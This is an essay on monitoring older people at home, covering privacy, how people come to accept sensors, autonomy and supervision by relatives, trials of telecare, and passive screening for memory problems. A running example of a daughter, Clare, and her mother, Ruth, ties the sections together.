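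The heart patients said they could accept more intrusive monitoring if a clinician explained why it was necessary, and one thought the level of intrusion should depend on how ill the person was. Complicated graphs could make them feel ignorant or judged, and they preferred friendly messages. Friendlier messages could therefore make a system feel less invasive without reducing the data it collects.

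People who feel watched don't always mind. Some of the residents interviewed in Philadelphia were glad to have somebody watching over them, and one called the sensor a "security blanket". Two let their neighbours believe it was a security camera, one of them to deter intruders. Visitors were sometimes more worried than the residents and asked whether the device was recording them.

Reducing obtrusiveness can also mean giving up control. In the system that Nieuwenhuys and colleagues described, patients pressed a button to send their readings to the hospital, so that they could check them first. The patients found this extra step annoying and wanted the readings sent automatically. Their preference makes sense for blood pressure, and they trusted the hospital, but automatic sending would also remove their chance to withhold a reading.

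### Does feeling watched put people off?

In surveys, many people are willing to use a device despite serious worries about it. Yi and colleagues found that 86.6% of respondents would try an emotion-sensing device and 57.9% worried that their emotional data might leak or be misused, so at least 44% were both willing and worried. The survey is weak evidence about older people, since only eight respondents were over 60. The devices were also hypothetical, and half the respondents finished the questionnaire in under four minutes.

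*Worried, deterred, and still interested* (Park, Niu and Cadet, 2026) surveyed 421 Americans aged 55 to 80 about smart home technology. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their privacy concerns, their fear of becoming dependent on technology, how useful and easy to use they expected the devices to be, whether people important to them would encourage them to use the devices, and what help they could get. The study then tested which of these ratings predicted an intention to use the technology.

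Considered alone, privacy concern went with lower intention (a correlation of −0.33). Once the model included the other factors, a one-point rise in privacy concern went with a fall of only 0.03 points in intention, which was not statistically significant. A one-point rise in fear of dependency went with a fall of 0.24 points, and a one-point rise in expected usefulness went with an increase of 0.64. People who worried about privacy also tended to fear dependency and to expect less benefit. Privacy concern may therefore have no influence of its own, or it may lower intention through these other attitudes, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which.

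Encouragement from others was more strongly linked to intention among people who worried more about privacy. Park and colleagues suggest that these people look to those they trust for reassurance. If so, Clare's opinion may matter most to her mother when Ruth has doubts.

By contrast, *Factors Affecting Universal Access to Smart Home Technologies Among Older Adults* (Yuan, Basha and Ng, 2026) found that privacy concern lowered intention among 326 older people living alone in three Chinese cities. The standardised coefficient for privacy concern was −0.281, compared with 0.358 for expected safety benefits. A standardised coefficient is the change in intention, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the predictor, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues. The different results could be due to the country, to living alone (only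 a third of the Americans did), or to the other factors in each model. The surveys give no reason to expect privacy concern to have one fixed effect.

These studies asked mostly or entirely about things people might do. *Adoption and Use of a Smart Home Connected Care System* (Pemberton, Carter and Mehandjiev, 2026) analysed a trial in which people had lived with monitoring for about six months. A British telecommunications company gave households an Amazon Alexa device, plug-in motion sensors and an app that notified a relative or other informal carer as the older person moved about. Of the 393 participants, 91 answered the survey.

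Pemberton and colleagues tested four possible predictors of intention to use the system: usefulness, ease of use, encouragement from others, and support such as Wi-Fi and help with setup. Together these explained 67% of the variation in intention. They report that ease of use and support were significant predictors and that usefulness was not, but their own figures suggest a different conclusion.

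Each predictor's t value should equal its coefficient divided by its standard deviation, and a t value above 1.96 counts as significant. Several of the published t values match coefficients in other rows instead of the ones beside them.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Published t value | t value that fits the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 0.075 | 2.441 | 0.673 |
| Usefulness | 0.572 | 0.673 | 5.764 |
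| Encouragement from others | 0.089 | 1.186 | 1.186 |
| Support | 0.232 | 5.764 | 2.441 |

For example, dividing the coefficient for usefulness, 0.572, by the standard deviation printed in the row for support, 0.099, gives about 5.8. The figures are almost certainly in the wrong rows. If so, usefulness was the strongest predictor, followed by support, and ease of use was not significant. This would also agree with Park and colleagues, who found that usefulness mattered most.

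Privacy was not among the four predictors, so the model cannot show whether it affected intention, but the written answers give some indication. Thirty-four comments praised the discreet monitoring. One participant liked being seen to be active "without feeling like I'm being watched", but wrote in another answer that it had taken a while to trust that the system wasn't watching everything. A survey might have recorded this person as uneasy on the first day and content six months later.

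### Willingness and continued use

Acceptance can mean being willing to have a system or continuing to use one, and many studies measure only the first. Zhang and Zhang separate willingness from the decision to start, actual use and continued use, because different things may influence each. They report a survey of 98 older people in Xiamen, China, who exercised and had used wearables. Of these, 53.1% had stopped using them, mainly because they found the devices impractical or complicated. Other reasons included privacy concerns, discomfort and poor batteries.

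People can stop using a device without finding it invasive. Nine people withdrew from the Philadelphia study, and Oh and colleagues mention reasons including trouble with installation or the internet, physical inactivity and personal matters unrelated to the study. Two others died. The number of dropouts would therefore have been a poor measure of how many people disliked being monitored.

People can also keep a device they find invasive, especially if it is passive. Ruth makes a small effort every day to wear her watch, so Clare can infer something about what her mother wants. Keeping a ceiling sensor takes no effort, and getting rid of it means asking somebody to remove it and perhaps explaining why.

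In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, published in 2012 as *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras with microphones in the homes of ten volunteer households for six months and logged the residents' use of computers, smartphones, television and store cards. Residents gradually got used to the surveillance even if they opposed it, and they found ways to keep some things private. Ten households are too few to show how common this reaction is. The experiment also predates smart speakers, and hardly any family would install so much equipment.

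More recent interviews fit the same pattern. Most people in the Philadelphia study said they hardly noticed the sensor, including some who had worried at first. The Dutch heart patients also said monitoring felt most invasive at the start, and they expected more intrusive methods to take longer to get used to.

### Muting, covering up and other ways of avoiding sensors

People who keep a device may still avoid it some of the time, though smart speaker owners seem rarely to mute theirs for privacy. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker users and 17 non-users, and found that users rarely used the privacy controls, which did not suit their needs. An owner who has muted her speaker has to get up and press a button before she can ask for the weather, and unplugging it is no more convenient.

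Khatun and colleagues cite interviews by Zeng and colleagues with 15 smart home users. Some avoided saying sensitive things near their speakers. Others took technical measures, such as blocking some of a device's internet traffic or putting it on a separate Wi-Fi network, though it is easier to change what one says or does. A company could learn from its records how often customers press the mute button, but not how often they go outside to discuss something private.

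Most participants in Philadelphia said the sensor did not affect their routines. Those who did make changes mainly tried not to be undressed in front of it. A woman who gets dressed before entering her living room may sincerely say the sensor doesn't bother her, because she has already changed her routine to accommodate it.

Some changes in behaviour are good for people. A few participants walked more carefully or exercised more because the sensor reminded them to. One was careful because she didn't want anybody to see her fall. This may have protected her, but it also meant she was conscious of being watched while walking around her own home.

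Other changes make the data misleading. One of the Dutch patients cut down on salt only on the day before he was due to take his measurements, so the hospital would have seen readings from his most careful days. He called this cheating, but said he had at least eaten less salt that day. Several patients thought that people would behave more naturally if they could forget the monitoring. That is a medical reason to make it unobtrusive, but it also means that the most accurate data would come from people who no longer think about being monitored.

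In a field study by Khatun and colleagues, 35 people installed software that showed which companies their smart home devices contacted and how often. They could mark the connections they would like to block. Those who thought the benefits of their devices outweighed the privacy risks wanted to block fewer connections and were more inclined to keep using the devices. In a second study, 132 people saw a simulated report that they believed described their own device. The main predictor of wanting to block connections in that study was a general concern about companies collecting personal data. Both studies measured what people said they would block or keep, so they don't show how many would accept a speaker that worked less well because of the blocking.

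### "People accept it, so it does not harm them"

Suppose Clare has had a sensor in the living room of her mother, Ruth, for a year. Ruth has never complained, and when Clare asks, she says it's fine. Clare concludes that the sensor does her mother no harm.

Clare has a reasonable case. Ruth has lived with the sensor, unlike the outsiders who disapprove of it. If it made her anxious or spoiled her mornings, she would probably know. Many participants in Philadelphia also described benefits, such as feeling safer alone at home. People who insist that the sensors harm these people should be able to explain how.

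Her conclusion is much weaker for harms that Ruth couldn't feel or wouldn't know about. If a company sold the data and her insurance premium rose, Ruth might never connect the two. Her comfort in the living room wouldn't be evidence that this hadn't happened. Even for harms she could feel, there are several reasons a person might say monitoring is fine.

Habituation means that people respond less to something the longer it goes on. Ruth no longer notices the sensor, though it collects as much in the twelfth month as it did in the first. This may be because a year passed and nothing bad happened, in which case her calm is partly based on experience. Or she may have just got used to it, as people get used to a ticking clock, which could happen whether or not the sensor was harmless.

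Clare could find out more by showing her mother, Ruth, what the system recorded last month, telling her who looked at it, and asking again. Oh and colleagues did part of this when they showed participants their walking data during the final interview. Most were still willing to share the data with doctors and family, which suggests that their acceptance did not depend on forgetting about the sensor. However, eight people said they needed somebody to explain the display before it was useful to them, and some could not interpret it at all. The interviewer also belonged to the team that ran the study, which may have made it harder for participants to voice criticism.

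Another reason is resignation. A person may dislike what a device does but think that objecting is pointless or that every alternative is just as bad. Before seeing any report on their devices, 15 of the 35 people in the field study by Khatun and colleagues disagreed that the devices served their best interests when handling personal data, yet they still owned them. Some may have decided that the benefits were worth it rather than resigned themselves. Either way, a company could not fairly cite these 15 customers as proof that people trust it. Lau and colleagues also found both deliberate trade-offs and resignation among smart speaker users.

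People may also accept a system because they don't know what it collects or infers. Khatun and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues in which about 30% of users wrongly believed that their smart home devices did not collect personal information such as their name and date of birth. In the same study, about 58% made the opposite mistake, thinking that a device's data would be stored forever when it was deleted after a time. Better information would therefore make some people more worried and others less. People may be just as unaware of inferences. When Ruth says "it's fine", she isn't agreeing to a program she has never heard of that looks for signs of dementia in the way she walks.

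The last problem is that the people questioned may not be representative. Everyone in the Philadelphia study had volunteered to have a sensor at home for a year, and the researchers interviewed only those who completed the year. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people who declined because they distrusted the device. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues invited nine patients whom clinicians had selected as able to reflect on their experience, and six agreed. In the British trial, fewer than a quarter of participants answered the survey. In the field study by Khatun and colleagues, 152 people completed the first questionnaire but only 35 the second.

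Suppose a company offers a sensor to 100 people, 40 accept it, and 36 of those say after a year that they are happy with it. The company can truthfully advertise that 90% of its users are satisfied, but they are only 36 of the 100 people who were offered the sensor. If a care home then installed the sensor in every room, it would be imposing the sensor on people like the 60 who refused, whom the 90% figure excludes.

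Refusal does not show that a sensor would be harmful, either. Someone who turns down a silhouette sensor because she imagines it filming her in the bath may be refusing something that would have helped her. The participants who relaxed when they saw the picture show that some objections rest on a misunderstanding. A family can correct the misunderstanding, but should accept the refusal if she still says no.

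Clare would learn more from her mother's acceptance if refusing were easier. She could tell Ruth what the system infers as well as what it records, offer to take the sensor down for a month, and make it clear that she won't be hurt or alarmed if Ruth prefers to live without it. If Ruth then asks for it back, Clare has good evidence that she wants it. She still won't know what the company may do with the data.

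## Autonomy and supervision by family and services

Autonomy means making one's own decisions about life, such as how to spend the day, what help to accept and which risks to take. It is easy to confuse with independence, which means managing without help. A woman who can't dress herself keeps her autonomy if she decides when to get up and what to wear. A man who cooks, cleans and shops for himself has little autonomy if he needs his son's permission to go out.

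Autonomy also differs from privacy. Ruth could exercise her autonomy by letting her daughter Clare see everything the sensors record, and would have less privacy as a result. If Clare disapproved of cameras and unplugged her mother's kitchen display without asking, Ruth would have more privacy but would not have chosen it.

*Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies, mostly interviews and focus groups, with people aged 65 or over. One woman liked being able to see who was at her front door and decide whether to answer. Another, who was over 70, disliked the idea of a sensor system because she thought it would be a step towards depending on somebody.

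### Does monitoring help people stay at home?

The main argument for monitoring older people is that it supports their autonomy:

1. Older people want to stay in their own homes.
2. Monitoring makes this safer, so they can stay for longer.
3. Therefore monitoring serves their autonomy.

There is good evidence that older Canadians want to avoid long-term care homes. Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, cite a survey in which 96% of Canadians aged 65 or over said they would do everything they could to avoid one. The survey dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have raised the figure. It also doesn't show how much supervision people would accept to stay at home.

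The second premise is harder to support, although several randomised trials have tested it. In *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013) recruited 2,600 people with social care needs through 217 general practices in England. Patients at some practices got an alarm unit and devices such as bed sensors and fall detectors, which sent alerts to a monitoring centre. The rest got usual care, which could include a pendant alarm.

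*Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* reports the results of ATTILA, Gathercole and colleagues' trial of assistive technology for people with dementia. According to *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, a companion paper about the participants' carers, the comparison group could have a pendant alarm, a key safe, and an unmonitored smoke or carbon monoxide alarm.

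Donelle and colleagues ran a trial with 313 pairs of home care patients and carers in two Canadian provinces. Some pairs received motion sensors, door contacts, pressure mats or cameras as well as their usual care. Alerts went to the carer, usually a relative, who decided whether to involve a health professional.

In the table, a ratio below 1 means that monitored people were less likely to move into care during the trial. The English figure is an odds ratio and the others are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people moved. The Canadian figures also count patients waiting in hospital for a care home place.

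| Trial | People | Follow-up | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (Steventon and colleagues) | 2,426 | 12 months | 0.95 (0.57 to 1.59) |
| ATTILA | 495 | 104 weeks | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12) |
| Ontario (Donelle and colleagues) | 174 | Up to 12 months | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.4) |
| Nova Scotia (Donelle and colleagues) | 139 | Up to 12 months | 1.1 (0.3 to 3.7) |

None of these results is statistically significant. ATTILA came close before adjustment, with a ratio of 0.76 (0.58 to 1.01), but the effect shrank once the researchers accounted for how well people in each group could manage daily tasks at the start. The Ontario interval runs from a large benefit to a moderate harm, and the Nova Scotia result points slightly the other way, so Donelle and colleagues are too generous in describing the Ontario result as a promising trend.

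The trials don't prove that monitoring is useless. Only about 3% of the people in the English trial moved into permanent care within the year, so there were few moves to prevent. The Canadian team aimed to recruit 480 patients but recruited far fewer. Many people in the comparison groups also had alarms, so the trials mostly compared more technology with less. The English trial began recruiting in 2008 and the Canadian one in 2017, and neither tested recent AI that looks for signs of illness in a person's routine.

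The evidence that monitoring prevents harm is no better. Steventon and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or in hospital admissions for falls, though fewer than a quarter of the monitored group had a fall detector. In ATTILA, people with the full technology had fewer quality-adjusted life years (a measure that combines length of life with health) after two years, based on their own ratings of their health.

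In Nova Scotia, monitored patients averaged 0.9 emergency department visits in the year before the trial and 1.5 in the year after they joined. In Ontario, the share of monitored patients who visited an emergency department fell from 84% to 65%. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomised ones. Donelle and colleagues suggest that visits rose in Nova Scotia because the sensors may have alerted carers to needs they had missed. Health officials there offered another explanation, that some families use hospitals to get a care home place sooner.

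If sensors do reveal more needs, they could lead to an earlier move into care. Wrede, Braakman-Jansen and van Gemert-Pijnen (2021), in *Requirements for Unobtrusive Monitoring to Support Home-Based Dementia Care*, interviewed 19 family carers and 16 professionals in the Netherlands. One benefit these carers expected was help in deciding when someone should move into residential care. Such a move may be right for the person, but the argument for monitoring is that it helps people stay at home longer.

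Even if monitoring did keep people at home, it would support their autonomy only if they had some say in it. If Clare hid sensors in her mother Ruth's house and they kept Ruth out of a care home for a year, Ruth would have stayed at home as she wanted, but she would not have decided whether to be monitored.

### When the alternative is a care home

Suppose Clare tells her mother, Ruth, that she can have sensors or move into a care home, and Ruth picks the sensors. Such pressure can make consent less than voluntary. It also weakens the claim that monitoring serves autonomy, because Clare decided what the options were and Ruth disliked both.

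In Clare's defence, Ruth's choice can be hard and still be her own. Frailty may have left her with few options, and Clare didn't cause it. If Clare is close to giving up as a carer, telling her mother so is more respectful than hiding it. Without the sensors, a care home might be Ruth's only option. The threat can be real, since at the start of the Canadian trial about a third of carers in Ontario and a quarter in Nova Scotia said they would consider moving the person into a home.

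This defence holds only if there are no other options. Clare could offer a pendant alarm or pay for more visits from the carer, and she has no good evidence that sensors would keep her mother out of a care home. Donelle and colleagues also cite estimates that 11% to 30% of Canadians admitted to long-term care could have stayed at home with adequate support. If a health service cuts home visits and then offers sensors as the only way to avoid a care home, it has created much of the pressure to accept them.

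Pressure may also help explain why people with cognitive impairment seem readier to accept monitoring. Fasoli and colleagues compared their findings on cognitively healthy people with a separate review of studies of people with cognitive impairment. Both groups valued technology that could detect falls and changes in health. But cognitively healthy people gave more weight to privacy and autonomy, while people with impairments tended to accept more drawbacks for even modest benefits.

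Fasoli and colleagues attribute this to greater frailty. A frail person has more to gain from a fall detector, so accepting one may be reasonable. She may also have fewer alternatives, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. It compares two reviews whose participants didn't all answer the same questions. The review of healthy people covered robots and tablets as well as sensors, and included no studies found after March 2022. A family shouldn't infer from this comparison that a relative with dementia no longer cares about running her own life.

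### Relatives who can question a habit

With a log of her mother Ruth's day, Clare can question habits that Ruth never mentioned. All 19 family carers in the study by Wrede and colleagues wanted monitoring to cover falls, 18 wanted it to cover sleep and daily rhythm, and 15 personal hygiene. Carers also hoped to check what the people they cared for told them about looking after themselves. In one study reviewed by Fasoli and colleagues, older people worried that relatives might end up "knowing too much" and use the data against them.

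Future voice assistants may also try to change people's habits. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) reports on eight workshops, held over four months, in which nine older people and family carers imagined assistants for care at home. The carers wanted, among other things, an assistant that would persuade older people to accept help, while the older participants mainly wanted information and emotional support.

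One carer imagined a video of the actor Harrison Ford reassuring an old person that it is all right to wear adult diapers. Another carer, an older adult herself, doubted that this was necessary. She thought people get less sensitive with age, and said "a diaper is a diaper". Participants generally agreed that imitating a familiar voice could help in some situations, such as reading to somebody who can't sleep. Using the voice to overcome a refusal would be more troubling, because the person might give in out of affection for someone who wasn't actually speaking to her.

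Participants wanted people to keep the right to make decisions about their own care. One carer feared that an assistant might insist that someone drink a gallon of water a day when they could barely manage eight ounces. An older participant wanted a "kill switch" in case the assistant went too far. Nine people discussing imaginary products can't show how common these views are, but their disagreement over persuasion suggests that a feature a carer regards as help may feel to the person receiving it like pressure to do something they have already refused.

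One reply to worries about family power is that nobody runs their life alone. On this view, often called relational autonomy, people work out what they want with others and rely on others to carry it out. Ruth may need Clare to arrange her appointments, argue with the insurer and notice when she is ill. Fasoli and colleagues draw on a similar tradition in care ethics, which emphasises that people depend on one another. The log could even strengthen Ruth's position. If Clare suspects her of skipping meals, for example, Ruth could use it to show that she does go to the kitchen at lunchtime.

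Some people feel freer when somebody is keeping an eye on them. One woman who lived alone and wore a wrist monitor felt safer because others could keep track of her when they weren't there. Another woman, who had sensors at home, wanted the nurses to be alerted to gradual changes in her routine because she knew she probably wouldn't notice or report them. She was using the system to make up for a weakness she recognised in herself, as someone might ask a friend to tell them when they should stop driving.

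These examples show that supervision and autonomy are compatible, but they don't justify all supervision by relatives. Ruth and Clare are working things out together only if Ruth can disagree and sometimes win. If Clare always makes the final decision because she has the data, she is governing her mother's life, even if she does it lovingly.

### Changing a habit because somebody will see it

Clare can also influence her mother without saying anything. Ruth might give up an activity because it would look bad in the app, or skip an afternoon nap so that Clare doesn't think she is getting weaker. One person in the studies that Fasoli and colleagues reviewed expected to feel like "a puppet on a string".

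But people have always behaved differently in company, and they often welcome the effect. In another of the studies, a person wearing an activity tracker admitted to walking "a little more while being monitored". If Ruth wants to walk more and knows that the watch encourages her, she is using it to do what she has decided to do. Calling this a loss of autonomy would be as odd as saying the same of arranging to walk with a friend.

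The naps are different because Ruth still wants them and has no better reason to stop than avoiding an awkward conversation. Clare could ask her mother which changes she is glad of. She can't learn this from the data, since a walk adds the same number of steps whether Ruth enjoys it or takes it to keep Clare quiet.

### Risks a person is entitled to take

Adults have the right to climb ladders, drink wine and walk on icy pavements, and they keep it at 79. Joseph (2025) argues in *Designing for dignity* that technology for older people should not assume that safety and efficiency override agency. This is an opinion article and doesn't settle how to weigh a particular risk, but it identifies a real temptation to put safety first, since people remember when Ruth falls more than when she doesn't.

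Monitoring adds to this temptation by making relatives feel responsible. Suppose Ruth stands on a stool to reach her good plates. If her daughter Clare doesn't know about it, a fall is an accident, but if a camera has shown Clare the stool every Sunday, she may feel that she should have prevented the fall. She may then forbid the stool partly to protect herself from guilt, though it is Ruth who wants the plates and would be hurt in a fall.

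There are good arguments for monitoring. Some risks fall on other people, such as the risk from a gas ring left on in a block of flats. A person with dementia may not understand a risk that she would once have avoided. Safety also often allows people to do as they like. A bad fall could take away the independence that Ruth values, and a fall detector might give her the confidence to take a bath when nobody else is in the house.

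Whether monitoring leaves Ruth free to take a risk therefore depends a great deal on what triggers an alert. If the system sends an alert when she falls, someone can come to help, but the decision to climb onto the stool is still hers. If it sends one as soon as she climbs onto the stool, someone may try to stop her. Although both alerts are for her safety, the second also lets other people supervise her choices.

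Older people disagree about whether users should be able to switch off a monitoring system. In one study that Fasoli and colleagues reviewed, some participants thought users should be able to do so whenever they liked. Others proposed a time limit, or no off switch at all, so that help would always come quickly. Ruth could reasonably choose any of these for herself, but that doesn't entitle her to choose for her neighbour, or Clare to choose for Ruth.

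### Control of a partner or an older relative

An abusive relative could use the same monitoring app as a worried one. Tiersen and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Home Sensing and Monitoring in Households With Dementia*, cite evidence that smart home technology can be part of a pattern of elder abuse. They consider the risk particularly relevant to people with dementia, who may be unable to use the technology themselves and may have others use it "on" them. They don't estimate how often this abuse happens.

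Suppose a son wants his mother to change her will. He uses a doorbell camera to see when her friends visit, and phones her during each visit until they stop coming. He learns from her smart speaker's history that she has asked for a solicitor's number. He needs no special skill, because he set up the devices and has the passwords. If anyone asks about the cameras, he can say that he worries about her falling.

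A controlling husband could also use home devices to monitor his wife. While he is at work and the children are at school, the events logged by Comcast's WiFi Motion would probably show him when she came home. He could also play back what she asked the smart speaker, or start a call to it that connects without her answering. These are ordinary functions of products already on sale, so this kind of control is possible, but we can't infer from them how many people suffer it.

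A wife in this position may be fully able to make her own decisions but unable to change the settings safely. If she unplugs the speaker, her husband will notice and may punish her. Advice to switch a device off is sensible for someone who merely dislikes it, but following it could put her in danger.

A good test of whether monitoring is care or control is what happens when the monitored person says no. Neither the presence of a sensor nor the account holder's explanation can settle the question. If Ruth asks her daughter Clare to remove a sensor, Clare may worry, argue and ask her to reconsider, and still be caring. But Clare is controlling Ruth if Ruth loses visits, money or peace by refusing, even if every sensor was installed to prevent falls.

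### Ruth is up at 3 a.m.

Clare's app has recorded movement in her mother Ruth's kitchen at about three in the morning on four nights this week. All four were weeknights, so it wasn't her son. Clare rings Ruth after breakfast and says, "You were up at three again. Please stop."

Ruth's autonomy is at stake because Clare wants to decide when Ruth may be in her own kitchen. This is true even though Ruth has lost little independence, since she gets up, makes tea and goes back to bed without help. Clare also may not have violated Ruth's privacy, if Ruth agreed to let her see the log.

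Clare has reason to worry about her mother, Ruth. Ruth might trip in the dark, and a sudden change in her nighttime routine could be a sign of illness. A daughter can also reasonably ask her mother for things. But whether "please stop" is a request depends on what will happen if Ruth says no. If Clare has recently mentioned care homes, Ruth may hear it as a condition for staying in the house.

Clare also doesn't know why her mother gets up. A carer in Singh and Martin-Hammond's workshops imagined an assistant that could help with someone who was "up all night". It would consider whether she was going to the bathroom too often or was irritable, and then suggest what to do. Looking for a cause is better than telling her to stop. But the imagined assistant would advise the carer, and the simplest way to find out why Ruth is in the kitchen is to ask her.

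*A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the monitored person the first chance to respond to an alert. The team monitored 48 older Americans on low incomes, most of whom lived alone, and excluded people with dementia. One alert, "Restless Night", went first to the participant, then to a relative or friend, and then to a community health worker, with a nurse available if needed. The team worded the alerts to avoid implying judgement, and sent those about the night no earlier than nine in the morning.

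Participants rarely used this chance. They answered 74 of the 4,719 initial emails and 368 of the follow-up text messages, so health workers and nurses dealt with most of the alerts. Participants much preferred a phone call. Sending the first message to Ruth would let her explain herself before Clare heard about the alert, but only if she noticed the message and wanted to answer.

Suppose Clare does ask, and Ruth says she has woken at three for years. She likes to have tea and listen to the radio while the street is quiet, and she sleeps for an hour after lunch. Clare might offer to put a light in the hall. She could also turn off the kitchen notifications and keep an alert for mornings when there is no movement. If Ruth understands that she could fall and still wants to get up for tea, Clare should accept her choice.

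A different answer could justify more intervention. If the waking is new and Ruth is in pain, Clare should urge her to see a doctor, though Ruth may still refuse. If Ruth has dementia and has twice gone out at night and got lost, Clare may have to lock the house or arrange for someone to stay. She would then be protecting Ruth from a serious danger that Ruth can no longer judge, which is a much better reason to intervene than wanting her mother to keep normal hours.

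If Clare just repeats her request every morning, Ruth may start lying awake in bed until it gets light. The app would then show a quiet night, and Clare would think her mother was sleeping better.

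## Screening without asking, false alarms and unwanted findings

Clare checks the log of her mother's nights to see how Ruth is living. Software could search the same log for signs of an illness that neither of them suspects. Using monitoring data this way, on people who have not asked for a test, is passive screening.

Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), a report for the World Health Organization, describes screening as sorting people who seem well into those who probably have a disease and those who probably don't. A screening test is quick to apply and isn't meant as a diagnosis, so anyone with a positive result still needs to see a doctor. Wilson and Jungner call screening repeated at intervals over a long period "surveillance". Home monitoring is closer to surveillance, although software may need weeks of readings to produce any result.

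The same sensors have other medical uses, which are easy to confuse with screening. The examples are invented.

| Use | What people know beforehand | Example in Ruth's home |
|---|---|---|
| Passive screening | Nobody suspects an illness | Software searches months of sleep data for signs of memory problems |
| Diagnosis | There is a reason to suspect one | A doctor examines Ruth, with the sleep data to hand, and decides what is wrong |
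| Following a known illness | Ruth has a diagnosis | The bed mat shows whether a new medicine has improved her sleep |
| Emergency detection | Something may be happening now | The mat registers that Ruth got up and didn't return, and Clare gets an alert |

Evidence that a bed mat works for one of these purposes doesn't show that it works for the others. A mat that reliably detects when Ruth leaves her bed may be useless for detecting early dementia. Mistakes also differ in seriousness. Clare can clear up a false emergency alert with a phone call, but a false sign of dementia may take months of appointments to rule out.

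### Ten conditions for a screening programme

Wilson and Jungner list ten conditions that a screening programme should meet. The right-hand column applies them to screening for memory problems with home sensors.

| Condition | Does home screening meet it? |
|---|---|
| The illness is an important health problem | Yes |
| There is an accepted treatment | Doubtful for people whom screening finds |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Depends on where the person lives |
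| The illness has a recognisable early stage | Partly: mild cognitive impairment |
| There is a suitable test | Not yet shown in ordinary homes |
| People find the test acceptable | Varies with the person and the sensor |
| Doctors understand how the illness develops | Partly |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No, if a sensor reading is all there is |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending | Unknown |
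| The search for cases continues over time | Yes |

Home sensing best meets the last condition, since a sensor can keep monitoring someone between clinic visits for years. But Wilson and Jungner consider the condition about treatment perhaps the most important. If treating an illness earlier doesn't help, telling someone about it earlier may harm them.

Even ordinary memory tests may not meet this condition. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, concluded in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening older adults against the harms. *Evidence Lacking on Cognitive Impairment Screening in Older Adults*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, explains why. Most trials of treatments were short, and the average improvements in cognition were small. Most of the evidence of improvement came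 from people with moderate dementia, and no treatment was aimed specifically at people found by screening.

The panel also considered a trial that compared 1,723 older adults who had a screening test with 1,693 who did not. The trial found no evidence that screening improved quality of life or reduced hospital visits, according to Advisory Board (2020), a health-care research company.

The panel did not conclude that screening fails, and it still encourages doctors to watch for symptoms and discuss them with patients and families. If Clare notices that her mother keeps losing track of conversations, a doctor should take that seriously. The panel is updating its review and published its *Final Research Plan* in June 2025.

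Doctors don't fully understand how mild cognitive impairment develops. Moon and colleagues describe a high probability of progression to dementia within one to three years. *Digital Tools for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a systematic review, puts the rate of progression at up to 10 to 15% a year. Even at 15%, only about 39% of people would have dementia after three years. Some people return to normal. Even a correct result would therefore leave Ruth unsure what to expect.

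It is also unclear where to draw the line between healthy and impaired. Wilson and Jungner point out that measurements such as blood pressure vary continuously across a population, so people near the borderline may far outnumber those who are clearly ill. They see no case for alerting borderline people until trials show that early treatment helps, and suggest telling anyone who does get a borderline result that she is not ill. An app that displayed Ruth's memory score in amber would alert her to a borderline result and could lead her to think she is ill.

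### Laboratory tests and life at home

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of impaired people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unimpaired people it does not flag. A test that flagged everybody would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

Moon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which digital technologies had an average sensitivity of 84% for mild cognitive impairment (95% confidence interval 79 to 88%). They don't mention the average specificity, which was 85% (80 to 89%). Across the 26 studies behind these averages, sensitivity ranged from 48 to 100% and specificity from 55 to 100%, so the averages are a poor guide to how well any particular product would work.

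A newer review raises doubts about whether such results would hold in ordinary homes. *Passive digital health technologies for Alzheimer's disease screening and diagnosis* (Matias, Prociów and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 studies of technology intended for use in daily life. Only 13 collected data wherever participants happened to be, while 12 took place in laboratories. The median study had 87 participants, and the most common recording period was one week.

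In the 19 studies that sorted people into groups, median sensitivity and specificity were between 80 and 90%. But the researchers tested their software by cross-validation, training it on some participants and testing it on others from the same study. This shows whether the software works for similar people with the same equipment, but not whether it would work for Ruth, who has a different watch and a grandson who visits at weekends.

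Moon and colleagues describe a longer study that observed 64 cognitively healthy older people at home for about two years. Those who later developed mild impairment tended to open their pillboxes later in the day and at less regular times. This is a plausible early sign, but many people take their pills late because they slept in, and a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals a screening test would classify correctly.

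### Screening by voice

Speech is an attractive signal because dementia can affect it early and many homes already have a microphone. But recent studies have mostly used set tasks, not conversation at home.

Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025), in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, analysed recordings of 89 people aged 65 to 94 reading commands to Alexa, such as a request for the date. On a short cognitive test, 30 scored in the normal range, 35 in the range for mild impairment and 24 in the range for dementia. People with higher scores spoke faster on average, but the groups overlapped, so a slow speaker could belong to any of them. Cohn and colleagues suggest that slow speech may be a "sensitive, albeit nonspecific" sign. They did not test how accurately speech rate would screen for impairment, and their participants read the commands, which is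 easier than thinking of them.

*Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment From Non-Semantic, Acoustic Voice Features* (Ding, Lister and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of people answering a tester's questions in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study. The paper compared 100 people with mild cognitive impairment to 100 without, matched for age, sex and education. The most useful clue was the number of filled pauses, such as "um".

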